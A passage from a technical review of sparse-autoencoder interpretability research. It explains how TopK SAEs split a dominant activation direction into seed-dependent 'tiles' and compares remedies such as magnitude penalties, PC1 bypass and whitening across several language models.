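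Sun, Stolfo and colleagues criticize such penalties on similar grounds and suggest SAE designs that set aside capacity for dense subspaces. PC1 bypass does this for one direction. A frequency penalty is easier to justify when someone mainly wants readable lists of active latents. Someone who wants to describe what the model represents could first repeat the subspace-removal test, before adding a penalty, to check whether the dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations.

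## How latents split up the dominant direction

Two opposite latents are enough to reconstruct PC1, but a TopK SAE often spreads it over 60 or more latents that each point only partly along it. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each training run produces different tiles, and deleting a single tile can hurt the model's predictions more than deleting almost any other latent. Researchers often choose which latents to study by measuring this damage, so the latents they choose can depend on the random seed.

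### Two tiles that reconstruct one signal

Suppose an activation is exactly 10v, where v is the unit vector along PC1. One latent with decoder direction v and activation 10 reconstructs it perfectly. So do two latents with the directions

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.866u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.866u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. Both directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with v. If both latents have activation 10, the parts along u cancel and the sum is 10v.

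The loss of a TopK SAE favors neither solution, because it contains only the squared error, which is zero for both. Both also fit easily within the limit of 64 active latents. Replacing u with another perpendicular direction gives a third exact solution, whose latents have a cosine of only 0.25 with d₁ and d₂. A match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, so two SAEs could reconstruct this signal identically without sharing any latents. Delisle and Tan prove that in three or more dimensions, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such a signal exactly.

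Deleting a tile breaks the cancellation. Without d₁, the reconstruction is 5v − 8.66u, so the error is 5v + 8.66u.

| Latents deleted | Squared error | Part outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 100 | 75 |
| Both | 100 | 0 |

Deleting one tile leaves as much error as deleting both, and three quarters of that error lies in a direction absent from the original signal. The effect is stronger when the tiles are less aligned with v. If both tiles have a cosine of 0.1 with v, each needs an activation of 50, and deleting one leaves a squared error of 2,500. That is 25 times the error from deleting both, and 99% of it lies outside PC1.

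In real models, these errors can be very large. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2 imply that extreme tokens lie roughly 3,000 from the mean along PC1. If 63 tiles, each with a cosine of 0.1 with PC1, reconstruct this distance in equal parts, each has an activation of about 480. Deleting one leaves a squared error of about 230,000 on that token, compared with the SAE's usual squared error of about 250 outside PC1 on such tokens.

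Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by deleting only part of each latent's contribution. For the 50 GPT-2 latents whose deletion raises the loss most, the separate increases add up to 4.83 nats. Deleting only the parts outside PC1 gives a total of 4.71 nats, and deleting only the parts along PC1 gives 0.06. The share from outside PC1 is lower in some models, at 78% in Pythia-6.9B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

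Deleting the latents together should shift most of the damage to the parts along PC1, because the parts outside PC1 then disappear together. Delisle and Tan found this in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they deleted the top 50 latents one at a time, the parts outside PC1 accounted for 92% of the damage. When they deleted all 50 at once, removing only the parts along PC1 did 4.43 nats of damage, compared with 1.98 nats for removing only the parts outside it.

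### Important latents that do not recur

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds per model, to find out how often important latents recur across seeds. They zeroed one latent at a time and ranked the latents by how much the loss increased, leaving out those that fire on fewer than about one token in a thousand. They then checked whether the top 50 had matches in SAEs trained from other seeds. The table compares the sharing rate of these 50 with that of the whole dictionary.

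| Model | w1 | Sharing, whole dictionary | Sharing, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

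In five models, only 4–13% of the top 50 latents have a match, compared with 47–63% of all latents. Llama-3.1-8B shows a smaller gap, as does Llama-3.1-70B, with 38% for the top 50 and 56% overall. In the Gemma models, the most important latents are also the most reproducible.

Across the ten models, the correlation between w1 and top-50 sharing is −0.93, mostly because the three models with the lowest w1 differ from the rest. Among the models with w1 above 93%, a higher w1 does not reliably mean less sharing. Comparing layers within Pythia-1.4B is more convincing, because the model stays the same. At layers 3 and 12, where PC1 holds 93–94% of the variance, top-50 sharing is 14% and 8%. At the last layer, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and sharing is 96%.

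The problem is confined to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, sharing is 5.5% for the top 50 latents, 45.8% for the top 150 and 60.1% for the top 300. Over all latents, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. But the top is the part researchers use, for example when they trace circuits.

### Tiles and canonical latents

Delisle and Tan measure a latent's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur about as often as the dictionary as a whole. Tiles begin at an alignment of 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and only 0.0–2.6% of them have a match. Latents with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, and Delisle and Tan call them canonical. Four of the ten dictionaries contain one canonical latent, Gemma-2-2B's contains two, and the other five contain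 none.

This pattern follows partly from geometry. If two latents both have alignment A, point the same way along PC1, and their components outside PC1 are perpendicular, their cosine is A. Two latents with an alignment of 0.8 that point the same way along PC1 therefore match unless their other components are strongly opposed. Two tiles with an alignment of 0.1 match only if they also point in similar directions outside PC1.

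Each model has between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its alive latents. Their share of the total ablation damage is 2 to 66 times as large as their share of the dictionary. The two Gemma models have the lowest ratios, which explains why their rankings look normal even though they contain tiles. The parts of the tiles outside PC1 also cancel least in Gemma-2-9B, where the sum of their squared lengths is about twice the squared length of their sum, compared with 457 times in Qwen.

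Delisle and Tan say Llama's gap is smaller because its tiles fire almost only on the BOS token. This can't be the whole explanation, because PC1's dominance in GPT-2 also depends almost entirely on the first position. One difference is that Llama's first token is always the same, so its SAE has a single fixed vector to reconstruct there.

Tiles are also hard to describe. Delisle and Tan had one language model write descriptions of latents and another use them to predict where the latents fire. For GPT-2, the average AUC was 0.47 for the 100 most important latents, slightly worse than chance, and 0.75 for 100 random ones. When the two language models swapped roles, the averages were 0.67 and 0.71, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which model does which task. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages with the original roles were 0.80 and 0.83.

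### Why training produces so many tiles

On extreme tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents have an alignment of at least 0.01. The SAE's initialization may explain this. For GPT-2, the SAE starts with 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, and each encoder row equals its decoder direction. On an extreme token, TopK selects the 64 latents that happen to point most strongly along PC1. By a rough calculation, these 64 already reconstruct about half of the token's distance along PC1 before any training.

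For the 64 latents to reconstruct all of PC1 while encoder and decoder stay equal, their alignments with PC1 have to add up to 1, an average of 1/64 ≈ 0.016. Training therefore has to increase the alignments only a little and make the latents' parts outside PC1 cancel. After that, almost no error remains to turn any one latent fully toward PC1. Another seed starts with a different 64 latents, so it ends with different tiles.

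Delisle and Tan did not test this account directly, but their GPT-2 experiments with ten seeds fit it. The median number of tiles was 35 with k = 32, 65 with k = 64 and 70.5 with k = 128. At k = 128, the average alignment needed is only 0.008, which would put many of the latents involved below the cutoff for tiles. Dictionary size made almost no difference. The median was 64 tiles when the dictionary was doubled and 65.5 when it was halved.

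Initializing one latent along PC1 reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%, even though training could have rotated the latent away from PC1. TopK can therefore converge to a single aligned latent, but it rarely does so from a random initialization.

The aligned start made reconstruction worse, raising the median content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165. It also reduced the number of alive latents from 2,864 to 2,106, which may explain the worse reconstruction. The half-size SAEs, with about 1,530 alive latents, had a content FVU of 0.176.

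### Why a magnitude penalty favors one aligned latent

Adding β times the sum of the latent activations to the loss breaks the tie between the solutions. Suppose latents with unit-length directions d_j and non-negative activations z_j reconstruct x exactly, and let e be the unit vector along x. Taking the dot product of both sides with e gives

‖x‖ = the sum, over all latents, of z_j (e·d_j) ≤ the sum of z_j

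because no cosine exceeds 1. The two sides are equal only if every active latent points exactly along x. In the example with a = 10, the aligned latent costs 10β and the two tiles cost 20β. Tiles with a cosine of 0.1 would cost 100β. As with any L1 penalty, this works only if the decoder directions are held at unit length.

Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, using five seeds and the same order of training data. "Partly aligned" in the table means an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3.

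| β | Top-50 sharing | Whole-dictionary sharing | Partly aligned latents | Sharing among these | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 65 | 2.7% | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 97 | 25.9% | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 461 | 63.3% | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 1,307 | 71.7% | 0.1387 |

The penalty raises top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active latents falls only from 64.0 to 63.5 and content FVU improves slightly.

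The tiles remain under the penalty, although the proof might suggest that one aligned latent would replace them. The number of partly aligned latents grows twentyfold, and they still make up 73% of the top 50. However, different seeds now produce the same ones. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the directions of matched latents, the average cosine between them was 0.17 without the penalty and 0.83 with β = 0.3. One possible reason is that the penalty discourages every kind of cancellation, including cancellation outside PC1. That would leave fewer equally good ways to arrange the latents, but it doesn't explain why so many of them partly align with PC1.

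The useful range of β is limited. In Pythia-1.4B, values up to 0.001 had no effect, and 0.1 raised top-50 sharing from 10% to 94%. At β = 10, only about eight latents fired per token and content FVU reached 0.54. In the GPT-2 experiments with ten seeds, the SAEs collapsed at β = 0.3, with almost no latents firing and a content FVU of 1.0. Delisle and Tan don't explain the collapse, but averaging the loss over coordinates instead of summing it would have made the same β 768 times as strong.

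Penalizing the weights also increases sharing, but it has a larger side effect. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of alive latents with a close match in both encoder and decoder rose from under 2% to about 35%, but at k = 40 the number of alive latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from this smaller dictionary.

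### Which sparsity objectives have the problem

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty already penalize magnitude, so they should not produce seed-dependent tiles. Delisle and Tan compared them with four other designs, including the Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The Gated SAE uses one set of scores to decide which latents fire and another to set their activations, and its sparsity penalty applies only to the first set.

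The table gives top-50 sharing. The ranking covers only the 1,500 latents with the largest mean squared activation, and some models have fewer seeds, so the TopK figures differ from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
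| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

Sharing is 95–100% for ReLU with L1 in every model. BatchTopK and JumpReLU behave much like TopK, as expected, since they restrict which latents fire but not how strongly. The JumpReLU SAEs here periodically reset their thresholds from the data instead of learning them. Differences in sparsity don't explain the result. When Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with five seeds and between 58 and 65 active latents for every design, GPT-2 sharing was 5.8% for TopK and 99.1% for ReLU with L1.

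The Gated results vary widely and are less reliable. One Qwen run diverged, and in Pythia-6.9B a slightly stronger gate penalty raised sharing from 15% to 77%. But the Gated design allows a more precise test of the cause. On GPT-2, adding a magnitude penalty with β = 0.1 raised sharing from 11% to 92%. Sharing still reached 89% when this penalty updated only the parameters that set the size of activations, but stayed at 10% when it updated only the encoder weights that both sets of scores use. The penalty therefore seems to work by controlling the size of activations.

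Dropping the L1 penalty avoids shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues found that TopK also reconstructs activations more accurately than ReLU at the same sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and how reliably latents recur, using layer 7 of GPT-2. ReLU with L1 explained 83% of the variance with about 62 active latents, and only 0.3% of its latents almost never recurred. TopK explained 89% with 64 active latents, but 9.8% almost never recurred. Adding a small magnitude penalty to TopK looks like a better compromise, at least for the most important latents.

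### How the test of importance changes the result

Setting a latent to zero is a severe test for a tile, because a tile may always be active on extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan therefore also replaced each activation with one drawn at random from the same latent's activations elsewhere. Top-50 sharing in GPT-2 was still only 4.0% when the draws included zeros, but it rose to 83.0% when they changed a latent only where it fired and used only nonzero values.

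This fits the cancellation explanation. If a tile has nearly the same activation on every extreme token, swapping one nonzero value for another leaves the cancellation mostly intact, so the tile ranks lower. The result also depends on how much PC1 varies among extreme tokens, as the explanation implies.

As described earlier, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average for its position. This changed the loss by at most 0.004 nats in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models, where sharing was 83.0–96.5% by the nonzero test. It raised the loss by at least 0.08 nats in Qwen and the three larger Pythia models, where sharing was only 27.5–52.0% by the same test.

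Zeroing a tile shows what happens when part of a nearly constant signal is missing, while swapping its nonzero values shows whether the tile's variation matters. Swapping is usually more relevant for someone who wants to know what distinguishes one text from another. Leaving the first position out of the ranking has a similar effect. On the same GPT-2 SAEs, it raised sharing from 5.5% to 70%, so the tiles there rank high almost entirely because of that position.

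The problem also occurs with other common measures. Setting latents to their average value gives 4.0% sharing in GPT-2, and multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 12.5%. With the gradient measure, even the Gemma models have less sharing among the top 50 latents than in the whole dictionary, with 45.5% for Gemma-2-2B and 16.0% for Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma models therefore appear unaffected when latents are ranked by ablation, but not when they are ranked by the gradient measure.

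The proof that tiles are interchangeable covers only a signal that lies entirely along PC1. In real SAEs, the latents that reconstruct PC1 also have to work with the rest of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan took trained SAEs for eight models, reinitialized the latents most aligned with PC1 in random directions, and retrained only those. In 40 attempts, none came within 1% of the reconstruction error that the original latents reached with the same amount of training. Once the other latents have adapted to one set of tiles, another set may not work as well.

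### How tiles fit into general seed dependence

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, and tiles are only a small part of this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared only if it matched in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs shared 42% of their latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

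Tiles can explain only a small part of the mismatch between runs. In GPT-2, about 53% of alive latents have no match in another run, but only about 2% are tiles. Training with PC1 removed leaves the share of all latents that match across runs about the same, at 44% to 68%.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and their results seem at first to contradict Delisle and Tan. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Removing random groups of stable latents did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

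The two results are compatible because a random group of unstable latents would contain few tiles. PC1 also seems to have been much less dominant in the activations that Gerasimov and colleagues scored. Their SAEs explain 89% of the variance at layer 7, while Delisle and Tan's smaller SAEs explain 99.6% at layer 6. As shown earlier, PC1 can account for a gap this large.

Gerasimov and colleagues also describe a more general version of the ambiguity behind tiles. They built synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered the plane itself. In GPT-2, too, unstable latents from different seeds span similar subspaces. Tiles from different seeds likewise reconstruct the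 same line along PC1 with different latents.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which independent training runs should find nearly the same dictionary and activations. One condition is that no two latents always fire together. The two tiles in the example violate it because both are active whenever the signal is positive, so the data can't determine how to divide the signal between them.

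## Removing or equalizing dominant directions before training

Tiles form because an SAE can rebuild PC1 from many different sets of latents, so removing PC1 from the training data removes the cause. The idea is older than SAEs. Mu and Viswanath's *All-but-the-Top* (2017) improves word vectors by subtracting their mean and deleting their top few principal components. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), the reasoning is that these components encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. Deleting PC1 from a language model's activations does serious damage, so PC1 must be added back to the reconstructions of an SAE trained without it.

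### PC1 bypass

Delisle and Tan call their version PC1 bypass. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training activations and the unit vector v along PC1 of the centered activations.
2. For each token, compute its position along PC1, p = v·(x − μ).
3. Train the SAE on x − μ − pv, which has no component along PC1.
4. When the SAE is in use, add back what was removed: x̂ = μ + b + Dz + pv.

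They estimated μ from five million activations and v from 50,000 of them. The coefficient p comes directly from the input, so each token needs one number in addition to its active latents. The decoder can still add small errors along PC1, but the training loss penalizes them.

In the five-token example, bypass stores the centered values of coordinate 2 as p, which are 80 for token A and −20 for the others. It then trains the SAE on (0, 0, 0, 0) for token A and (0, 0, ±1, ±1) for the others. This removes both the massive activation and the −20 offset it caused in every other token.

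The table compares bypass to standard TopK SAEs. The last column shows how much less the SAE raises the model's loss with bypass, measured with one seed.

| Model | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Reduction in content FVU | Reduction in added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
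| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

In the seven models whose most important latents recur less often than the average latent, bypass raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The two Gemma models had little room to improve, and the change in Gemma-2-9B could be due to chance. Content FVU fell in all nine models tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%, but only Qwen's fell by more than 5%. The smaller reductions in loss are also less certain. On a smaller set of texts with three seeds, GPT-2's loss was 4.114 with either kind of SAE.

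Part of the gain comes from freeing latents that a standard SAE uses to reconstruct PC1. On extreme tokens, these can be nearly all of its active latents. On each ordinary token, Qwen's standard SAE also has about 27 active latents partly aligned with PC1, compared with three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B.

A misplaced center may explain this. If 1.9% of Qwen's tokens lie about 15,000 from the mean, the mean must lie about 290 from the ordinary tokens. The decoder bias could remove this offset, but at a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam can move each coordinate of the bias by at most about 6 in 20,000 steps. If the offset is concentrated in a few coordinates, latents have to supply most of it on every token. Centering on the geometric median might therefore provide some of bypass's benefit in Qwen without removing any direction. Delisle and Tan centered on the mean, so their results can't separate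 the effect of correcting the center from the effect of removing directions.

### A fair budget and a dominant direction

Bypass uses 65 numbers per token, while the standard SAE uses 64. To make the comparison fair, Delisle and Tan retrained the bypass SAEs with 63 active latents. The retrained SAEs kept 75% of the improvement in content FVU in GPT-2, 80% in Pythia-1.4B, 68% in Gemma-2-2B and 99% in Qwen, so the extra number explains less than half of the gain in each model.

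Bypassing PC1 is useful only where PC1 dominates. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised top-50 sharing from 14% to 68% at layer 3 and from 8% to 92% at layer 12. At the last layer, where PC1 does not dominate, sharing fell slightly from 96% to 92%. Removing more components adds little. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M with two seeds, sharing was 4% with nothing removed, 86% without PC1, 90% without the top two components, and 74% with 20 components removed.

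The results for images are weaker. In DINOv2, bypass lowered content FVU from 0.343 to 0.333, while removing a random direction left it at 0.344. But the share of all latents with a match in another run fell from 29% to 17%. It fell by a similar amount when registers removed the extreme patches, so the drop is probably due to the loss of the dominant variance rather than the bypass procedure.

### Other designs and crosscoders

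Bypass also helps other designs that do not penalize the size of activations. In GPT-2, it raised top-50 sharing from 17.5% to 64.0% for BatchTopK and from 11.5% to 66.5% for JumpReLU. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 100% sharing with or without bypass.

A magnitude penalty can produce more sharing than bypass. In the GPT-2 experiments with five seeds, TopK SAEs reached 94.9% sharing with a penalty of β = 0.3, 65.8% with bypass alone, and 94.8% with both. Bypass reconstructed the content slightly better, with a content FVU of 0.137 against 0.139.

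The largest improvements outside Qwen are in crosscoders. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B: two identical copies of layer 12; the same copies with p doubled in the second; layers 12 and 16; and layer 12 at two points in the model's training. With standard training, 3–4% of the 50 latents that contributed most to reconstruction had a match in another run. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to 83–93%, while removing a random direction from each gave 1–3%.

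Content FVU also fell by 21–31% for crosscoders, compared with 1.6% for ordinary SAEs on the same model. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Removing a single PC1, computed from the two inputs joined, raised sharing about as much and requires one extra coefficient instead of two.

### Excluding aligned latents from the ranking

If an SAE is already trained, the remedy that takes the least work is to change only how its latents are ranked. Delisle and Tan drop every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 and rank the rest by ablation damage as usual. The SAE and its reconstructions stay the same.

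This post-hoc exclusion removes only 0.7–3.9% of the alive latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 have a match in another run, about as many as with bypass. The new top latents have smaller effects. In GPT-2, deleting one raises the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for the old top 50 and 0.014 for the top 50 of a bypass SAE. Most of the 0.097 increase came from deleting one tile and breaking its cancellation with the others, so the exclusion loses little of value.

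A fixed cutoff of 0.01 is too strict for narrow models, because a random direction in d dimensions has an average alignment of 1/d with PC1. About 2.4% of random directions exceed the cutoff in Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, but almost none do in a model with 2,048. The exclusion removed 3.9% of latents in Pythia-70M, and more than half of those may be unrelated to PC1. A cutoff at a fixed multiple of 1/d would avoid this. The rule also drops the canonical latents that recur in every run, so anyone interested in PC1 itself would need to examine those separately.

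### Can the new top latents change the model's behaviour?

Reproducible latents could still be useless, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the top-ranked ones control subject–verb agreement. They gave the model a sentence whose subject determines whether "is" or "are" comes next, then copied in the activations of five latents from a second sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number. The edit succeeds if the model's preferred verb switches. As a control, copying from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject has changed must leave the preference the same. For each ranking, they chose the five latents from the top 50, using sentences not in the test.

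| Model | Standard ranking | Post-hoc exclusion | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Post-hoc exclusion uses the same SAE as the standard ranking, so the latents for grammatical number were already in the dictionary, ranked below the tiles. One latent accounts for most of the effect, since editing a single latent in Pythia-1.4B already gives 31.8% success with post-hoc exclusion. Doubling the size of the edit raises success to 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 49% in GPT-2, while the standard ranking stays at 0% in both. Replacing the chosen latents with their closest matches from another seed barely changes the success rates.

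Gains were smaller on a harder task, in which the model had to choose the right name at the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2's success rate rose from 0.4% to 12.3% with post-hoc exclusion and to 9.9% with bypass, but success rates stayed below 4% in every other model.

### Descriptions and probes

The scores for automated descriptions are mixed. For each of the two language models that wrote descriptions, the table shows the average AUC for the 100 most important latents, first standard and then bypass.

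| Model | Qwen2.5-32B describes | Mistral-Small-24B describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.76 |

The scores of randomly chosen latents barely change, so bypass mainly changes which latents reach the top. Llama's drop in score may be weak evidence about quality, because its tiles fire almost only on the BOS token, which is very easy to describe and predict. The gains in other models are also less certain. The scores for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B fell slightly with bypass when the test used only negative examples on which a similar latent fires and Mistral wrote the descriptions.

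In sparse probing, a simple classifier predicts a property of a text from a few latents. Delisle and Tan used 20 latents and four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Across eight models, bypass changed accuracy, averaged over the tasks, by between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points, as expected if PC1 holds nothing relevant to these tasks. A classifier given only PC1 reached 38–40%, compared with about 35% for uniform guessing, and removing PC1 from the full activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

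### PCA whitening

Bypass deals with one direction. PCA whitening rescales all of them. It finds the principal components v_i of the centered activations and their variances λ_i. Each token's new coordinates are

y_i = v_i·(x − μ) / √(λ_i + ε),

where the small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. With ε = 0, every component has variance 1. The SAE reconstructs y, and inverting the transformation returns the result to the original space:

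x̂ = μ + the sum, over all components, of √(λ_i + ε) ŷ_i v_i.

Delisle and Tan set ε to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. The table compares whitening with bypass, each using 64 coefficients in total. It gives results after inversion, relative to the standard SAE.

| Model | Content FVU, bypass | Content FVU, whitening | Total FVU, bypass | Total FVU, whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −1.6% | −1.6% | −1.7% | +13% |
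| Pythia-1.4B | −1.2% | −1.4% | −1.2% | +4.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −1.2% | +1.2% | −1.2% | +12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −37.6% | −39.4% | −38% | +142% |

In Qwen, whitening and bypass both cut content error by well over a third and lowered the model's loss by the same amount. But whitening multiplied total error by 2.4, because training gives errors along PC1 little weight and undoing the whitening then magnifies them. Bypass avoids this increase because it copies PC1.

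The results in Qwen are similar because ε is much larger than the variance of most components. If PC1's variance is scaled to 1, ε is 0.0001 and the average variance of the other 3,583 components is about 0.0000003. For most components, √(λ_i + ε) is therefore almost exactly 0.01. Whitening divides them all by nearly the same number and shrinks PC1 a hundredfold relative to them, which is close to removing it. In Gemma-2-2B, the average component has slightly more variance than ε, so the method comes much closer to full whitening, and it made content error worse.

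### Whitening on SAEBench

The best evidence for whitening comes from measures other than reconstruction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. They used dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, with three sparsity penalties for ReLU and two values of k for TopK. They report 40 configurations, 24 for ReLU and 16 for TopK, but the settings they list give only 20, so they probably counted the whitened and unwhitened SAEs separately.

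They scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs. Its sparse-probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks. Another test, SCR, deletes latents to remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier. TPP deletes the latents tied to one class and checks whether accuracy drops only for that class.

| Measure | TopK | TopK, whitened | ReLU | ReLU, whitened |
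|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| SCR | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.176 | 0.271 |
| TPP | 0.141 | 0.152 | 0.021 | 0.098 |
| Variance explained | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.954 |

With whitening, probing accuracy rose by about 5.5 points for both TopK and ReLU SAEs. The changes in SCR and TPP were small enough to be due to chance for TopK but large for ReLU, where TPP rose by 372%. The ReLU scores started low, however, and remained below those of ordinary TopK SAEs on both measures. Loss recovered understates the drop in fidelity because its baseline is weak. For TopK, the part of the loss not recovered tripled, from 0.010 to 0.032.

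Removing PC1's dominance probably doesn't explain the gain in probing, since Delisle and Tan's single-latent probes were about as accurate with bypass as without it. Sarawatula and Klindt explain the gain with a simulation in which they mixed two sparse signals in a plane and tried about a million pairs of directions. The pair that gave the sparsest code was also the most accurate after whitening, but not before. This result is standard when there are as many signals as dimensions, but SAEs are trained to find many more signals than that, so the argument doesn't carry over directly.

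### Latents that stay dead after centering

Whitening is more clearly useful where centering fails. In Evo1, four of 4,096 components account for 99% of the variance, and nearly all pre-activations follow the same few signals. Simon and colleagues found that centering reduced the share of dead latents at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training.

A simplified case shows how this kills latents. Suppose only one signal s varies, and two latents have pre-activations of 5s and 3s. When s is positive, the first latent has the higher pre-activation, and when s is negative, neither can fire. The second latent is therefore never selected over the first. Its pre-activation still varies from token to token, so it isn't stuck as it would be with a mean offset. In Evo1, the median variance of pre-activations was 2.9 times as high for live latents as for dead ones.

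Whitening eliminated dead latents at initialization in Evo1 and every other model tested. Partial whitening is enough. When Simon and colleagues replaced each variance λ with λ^(1−α), the share of dead latents fell steadily as α rose and reached zero at about α = 0.6. At that setting, a component that had 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much.

Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance was less effective, leaving 49% of latents dead. Rescaling doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so if two always move together, most of the variance stays along the line they share. This method takes less compute and might work better when the dominant directions are single coordinates. The image generator FLUX.1 seems to be such a case, since most of the variance there lies in a few coordinates. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*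 (2025) reports fewer than 1,000 live latents in FLUX.1 SAEs trained without normalization.

To find the layers at risk, Simon and colleagues normalize each token and compute the effective rank,

exp(− the sum, over all components, of p_i log p_i),

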